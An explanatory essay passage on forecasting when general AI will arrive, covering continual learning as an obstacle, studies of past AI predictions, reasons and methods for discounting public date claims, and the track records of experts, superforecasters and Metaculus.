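People who date six problems separately would probably give a later date for general AI, but partly for a bad reason, since they may treat the problems as independent even if a single advance could solve them all. With a five-year median for each problem, independence would put the last solution 16 years away. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who first considered particular occupations also gave much later dates for full automation.

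The problems on these lists do seem connected. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned from 971,000 human games, or roughly 18 years of continuous play. An AI employee could not learn an office's procedures that way, because no office produces so many examples of them. A method that learned from a handful of examples would therefore solve data efficiency and a large part of continual learning. Patel thinks it would largely solve robotics too, since people learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice.

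Forecasters should therefore answer conditional questions, such as when AI will be reliable if continual learning arrives in 2029. Each question would also need a test. Bouchard warns against reducing such problems to numbers before anyone understands them. That is reasonable advice for research, but nobody can score a forecast of when "hierarchical planning" will be solved until someone defines what would count as solving it. Patel's video editor is a better target, though he is the only judge of it.

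Under the same proposal, forecasters consider how long researchers have already been working on a problem. Papers on hierarchical planning by trial and error go back to the early 1990s. By Gott's rule, a problem that was 36 years old at the start of 2026 has a 14% chance of being solved by the start of 2032, far below Patel's 50%.

Researchers did less work on continual learning in those years than one might expect from so long a period. *Too early for continual learning*, a post by a former research intern at Facebook's AI laboratory, says that networks with built-in memory fell out of favour partly because the benchmarks of the time did not require memory. It argues that continual learning was in a similar position, because researchers had little reason to build a system that learns for months when the tasks took minutes. For most of the period they also had only small networks to work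 with. The forum proposal itself criticises the industry for spending very little on new basic science compared with scaling up language models. If these accounts are right, the past failures are weaker evidence that the problem is hard, though a continued lack of money would also delay the solution.

### Whether general AI needs it

Inferring that AGI is far off because continual learning is unsolved assumes that AGI requires continual learning. Whether it does depends on the definition. Patel defines AGI as a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and most such jobs involve months of learning on the job. *A Definition of AGI* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and an adult who could form no lasting memories would not count as proficient in every respect. Legg's test would probably also reveal a lack of continual learning, because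 it gives teams of people months to look for any ordinary cognitive task that the system fails. But a system might pass Hassabis's Einstein test in one very long session and remember nothing afterwards.

Even if an AGI must be able to learn on the job, developers may not have to solve that problem separately. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the leading companies as betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of practice environments will give them enough general problem-solving skill to make up for poor learning. Nathan Lambert similarly argued in his newsletter Interconnects that with enough scale, the result will be indistinguishable from how people learn.

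Memory aids are the other possible substitute. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 2.5 million words in six months, or some 3.3 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens at once. Whether text can convey what the employee learned is a harder question than whether a model can take in enough of it. Patel's saxophone example suggests that text cannot, but playing an instrument is a physical skill, and much office work already consists of text. Mowshowitz adds that, unlike the beginner in Patel's story, a model can work from an enormous set of notes, write its own tools, and restart in exactly the same state as often as necessary. For Patel's essays, he suggests opening each session with a collection of earlier corrections.

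Seventeen months and several generations of models later, Patel still cannot replace his editor with AI, which supports his view as far as his own work is concerned. But this is one person's experience, and the cause may be partly commercial. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that ordinary extra training on Patel's feedback would solve the podcast tasks, but that companies did not offer it in a convenient form. He also pointed out that in software engineering, AI did worse than people who were given only three hours, which is too little time for learning on the job to explain the difference.

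Continual learning could also be solved gradually. Suppose an AI system improves 5% as much as a person would from six months in a job, and this share doubles every year. The share reaches 25% after 2.3 years, which might be enough for a customer-service company, and 100% after 4.3 years. Two forecasters who agree on all of this could still disagree by two years about when continual learning is "solved".

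Solving continual learning might not lead to AGI either. Patel recalls that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each once looked like the last obstacle to AGI. He wrote in December 2025 that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He expected that by 2030 continual learning would be much better and he would have a new list of what was still missing.

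## How forecasters discount public claims about dates

Bouchard, Hassabis and Patel named many of the same unsolved problems but reached very different dates. Someone who can't judge their technical arguments has to decide how much weight to give each date. For guidance, Armstrong and Sotala looked at earlier predictions. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the speaker gave a range.

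Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The dates in the 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing in the data suggested experts were better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

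The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 were predictions marked "expert authority", which described how the speaker had arrived at the date and apparently meant relying on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by occupation, using an edited version of the data.

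| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are very small, but they appear to differ. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, argued that the paper's main conclusion still holds because experts disagreed by decades, many past predictions had failed, and research suggests that people can hardly develop expertise in this field.

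The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so no failed prediction could have put AI much more than 60 years ahead. The 95 predictions are also not independent. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with only 65, which leaves out duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

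Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might still save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of it. If the theory were true, older people would also expect a shorter wait, but AI Impacts found practically no correlation between age and predicted wait in the cleaned data.

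### When expert judgment is good

Armstrong and Sotala summarise psychologists' findings on which kinds of task experts judge well. Experts do best when the task repeats, when what they judge is stable, and when they agree on what they are looking at. It also helps if they can break the problem into parts and analyse it objectively. Quick feedback is one of the most important conditions. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain, for example, finds out the next day whether it rained.

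Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions. It will first arrive only once, researchers disagree about what it is, and someone who predicts 2045 may wait decades for feedback. Armstrong and Sotala thought AI prediction clearly met only one condition, that people expect some errors. A researcher can therefore know a great deal about neural networks and still have had no practice at making such predictions.

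Forecasters can make their task easier by splitting the question up, building a model, or making smaller predictions that come due within a year. The *AI 2027* forecasters did all three. Most superforecasters earned their title, and got their feedback, by answering questions about world politics. Tetlock and Karger cite evidence that they stayed accurate over several years of such questions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that this skill may not carry over to distant events unlike anything in the past.

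### Reasons to give a claim less weight

Discounting a claim means letting it change one's estimate less than it would if the speaker were well informed and impartial. Discounting "AGI next year" usually produces a later date than the speaker's, but discounting "never" produces an earlier one.

One reason to discount public predictions is that the people who make them are not typical of everyone who has an opinion. As AI Impacts (2015) notes, someone who expects AI after 2050 may not mention it, and then nobody records a prediction. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI within 20 years and 70 expect it later. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second state their views in public, 15 of the 22 public predictions (68%) will put AGI within 20 years.

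AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* adds that people are more likely to join a field if they expect it to succeed. In the cleaned data from 2000 onwards, the median predicted date was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though about half showed no clear difference.

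Claims that AI is far off are also filtered. A philosopher who thinks he has proved machine intelligence impossible will publish the proof, while a colleague who sees no obstacle has nothing to publish. This may partly explain why half of the "others" in Armstrong's table put AI more than 75 years away.

Speakers also have motives for making bold claims. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". The head of an AI company can use an early date to raise money. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* thought these incentives were strong enough that people should treat company leaders' dates as weak evidence, however able the leaders are.

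Researchers can also have a motive to name late dates. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come within a few decades, partly because they had learned from the failure of the first predictions. In 1976 the AI scientist Drew McDermott described the field as "always on the border of respectability", so a researcher who privately expected fast progress had good reason not to say so.

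If the target is vague, nobody can tell whether the claim came true. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, ends its nine predictions for the following twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI. The report is otherwise unusually careful. It graded its ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet them all. But that rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027", which states no conditions.

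A claim that a technology will never arrive can be just as vague. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who follows written rules to produce good answers in Chinese without understanding a word, and argued that a computer running a program does not understand anything either. Armstrong and Sotala note that some versions of this argument make no testable prediction, because their supporters would deny that a machine understood even if it behaved exactly like a person.

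Finally, speakers usually face little penalty for being wrong. One explanation for the popularity of "about twenty years" is that the date is near enough to make the speaker's work seem relevant but too far away to embarrass the speaker during the same career. Repeating that estimate doesn't prove bad faith, since a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate would also keep giving the same number of years. Even missing a short deadline doesn't always bring a penalty, as the carmakers' executives discovered. Someone who says "never" sets no deadline and can't be proven wrong until the technology arrives.

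### From a claim to a probability

A listener can turn these reasons into a number in five steps. The first is to restate the claim as an event that someone could check. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs little more than agreed rules for the test. Tetlock and Karger's panel avoids the need for restatement by asking specific questions, such as when self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips.

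Restating a claim can easily make it weaker or stronger. The philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain mathematical sentence about itself. Armstrong and Sotala restate this as a prediction that self-reference will cause problems that programmers of advanced AI must solve. Their version is testable and more likely to be true, but it no longer rules out AI.

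The second step is to look up the speaker's past predictions, preferably in the original words. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Muehlhauser reports that Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and that the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1960 another pioneer, Herbert Simon, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. The field was less confident than its famous quotations suggest. Of 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that.

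A record should also include ordinary predictions. AI Forecast Ledger lists misses by Geoffrey Hinton on replacing radiologists, Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce. But it aims to log the "loudest" predictions, so its tally of one success in five does not measure how often these people are right in general. A count of hits and misses also treats a claim that comes true six months late the same as one that never does.

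The third step is to set a starting probability before taking the claim into account, which can come from a base rate or a trend. The fourth is to ask what the speaker knows that others don't. The Wright brothers' telegram of December 1903 deserved more weight than Newcomb's essays because the brothers had just tested their machine. Similarly, the head of an AI company has seen results from unreleased models. Those results are direct evidence about what the company can sell next year, but much weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

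The last step is to ask how much likelier the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener gives a system a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and then the company developing it announces that it will. The listener thinks the company would announce this 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The new probability is

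(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

The announcement is evidence, but only weak evidence, because the company would often have made it anyway. If the company had said nothing, the same assumptions would have lowered the probability to 14%. The result changes a good deal with the speaker's habits, as these invented cases show:

| Statement | How often, if arrival is near | How often, if it is not | From 20% to |
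|---|---|---|---|
| "Soon", from a company that says so regardless | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| "Soon", from the company in the example | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| "Soon", from a company that is seldom wrong | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| "Soon", from a habitual sceptic | 10% | 2% | 56% |
| "Not soon", from the same sceptic | 90% | 98% | 19% |

Forecasters learn almost nothing when a sceptic gives their usual answer, or when a company that always promises early arrival promises it again. They would learn much more if either gave an answer that went against habit.

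Several similar claims may add little to the first. If three companies like the one in the example made the same announcement independently, the probability would rise from 20% to 46%. If all three were relying on the same published result, it would stay close to 27%.

In practice nobody knows that the figures are 60% and 40%. A listener doesn't need them if the speaker's record is long enough. If 27 of a company's last 100 comparable announcements came true, a listener can estimate that the next one has a 27% chance of coming true, but few speakers have made close to 100 comparable claims about AI.

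### Who has been right about AI so far

Some groups of forecasters now have a track record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to come due, out of 172, from the 2022 tournament that also produced the olympiad forecast. Four of the 38 were about AI tests, including benchmarks for mathematics problems (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

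| Test | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the rate of progress, superforecasters more than experts. The four results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same improvements in language models raised several of the scores, so the true ratio is far lower.

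Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 600,000 by experts and 320,000 by superforecasters. These results fit the idea that experts are often optimistic about their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

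The forecasts of the institute's newer panel have also lagged behind progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so more than four fifths of the expected gain had come in under three weeks.

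Superforecasters no longer give later dates than experts. For eight-hour tasks at the same reliability, their median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. If most of the panel agrees this century that AGI exists, superforecasters expect it to do so in 2047 and experts in 2050.

Todd scored his own forecasts along with other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most people predicted a lower score, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment yet.

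The largest error Todd reports came from more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In December 2024 they predicted when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium problems. Their median answer was about 2054, nearly 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### The case against heavy discounting

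Todd found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who heard "in six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have done well. According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders were saying in January 2025 that AGI was two to five years away. Multiplying those times by the same factor of one to three gives a range from 2027 to 2040. This correction comes from short deadlines and may not hold for AGI, but it is much milder than ignoring the leaders.

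A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and it may not change much from year to year. If a company that has always wanted to sound optimistic suddenly predicts earlier dates, it may have learned something, though that inference is weaker when the company is about to raise money. 80,000 Hours lists selection effects and hype among company leaders' weaknesses as forecasters, but says they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

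Forecasters often justify discounting public claims heavily by saying that AI researchers have repeatedly announced since the 1950s that human-level AI was near. Muehlhauser's history gives this limited support. Hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The next wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial tasks. This history looks more like one long period of predictions that were too early than an unbroken series of false alarms.

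Discounting can also lead people to dismiss a correct claim. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict how far AI would get in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd's comparison covers only eighteen months of unusually fast progress, and anyone who habitually names early dates will look accurate in such a period. Carmakers' executives had also seen technology that the public had not, and they missed nearly all their dates. Inside knowledge and recent accuracy are reasons to discount a company's claims about its next product only lightly, but they justify less confidence in a date for AGI, because no one has a record of predicting it.

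### The Metaculus date for AGI

Listeners who don't want to rely on one speaker can start from a forecast that combines many people's views. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, though there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, so the results better support using such platforms to forecast next year's benchmarks than to forecast AGI.

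Barnett (2020) set out four conditions for AGI in the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and about 1,800 people have since forecast when a system will meet them.

| When | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 |
| 2022 | 2037 |
| 2023 | 2033 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |

The date has moved in both directions. In February 2025 Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. The median then moved three and a half years later in eight months, but a saved copy of the page from March 2026 shows that it had since moved a year earlier. That forecast predates AI's solutions to two Millennium problems, so active forecasters may well name an earlier date now, as Lifland and colleagues did in November for a superhuman AI researcher.

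80,000 Hours criticises Barnett's conditions as both too strict and too lax. They require general robotic abilities, which a system doesn't need to do most office jobs. But they don't require it to work independently on long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus's AGI forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, which may cause the same selection effect as among researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a median nearly two decades later, but it uses a different definition.

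People can now also get forecasts from AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on conventional questions, such as who will win an election. Until recently, anyone who wanted a forecast that good on their own question had to hire a team of superforecasters, which took weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Researchers do not yet know how much accuracy AI forecasters lose on other kinds of question, including conditional ones. AI forecasters, like human ones, have had no feedback on dates for AGI.
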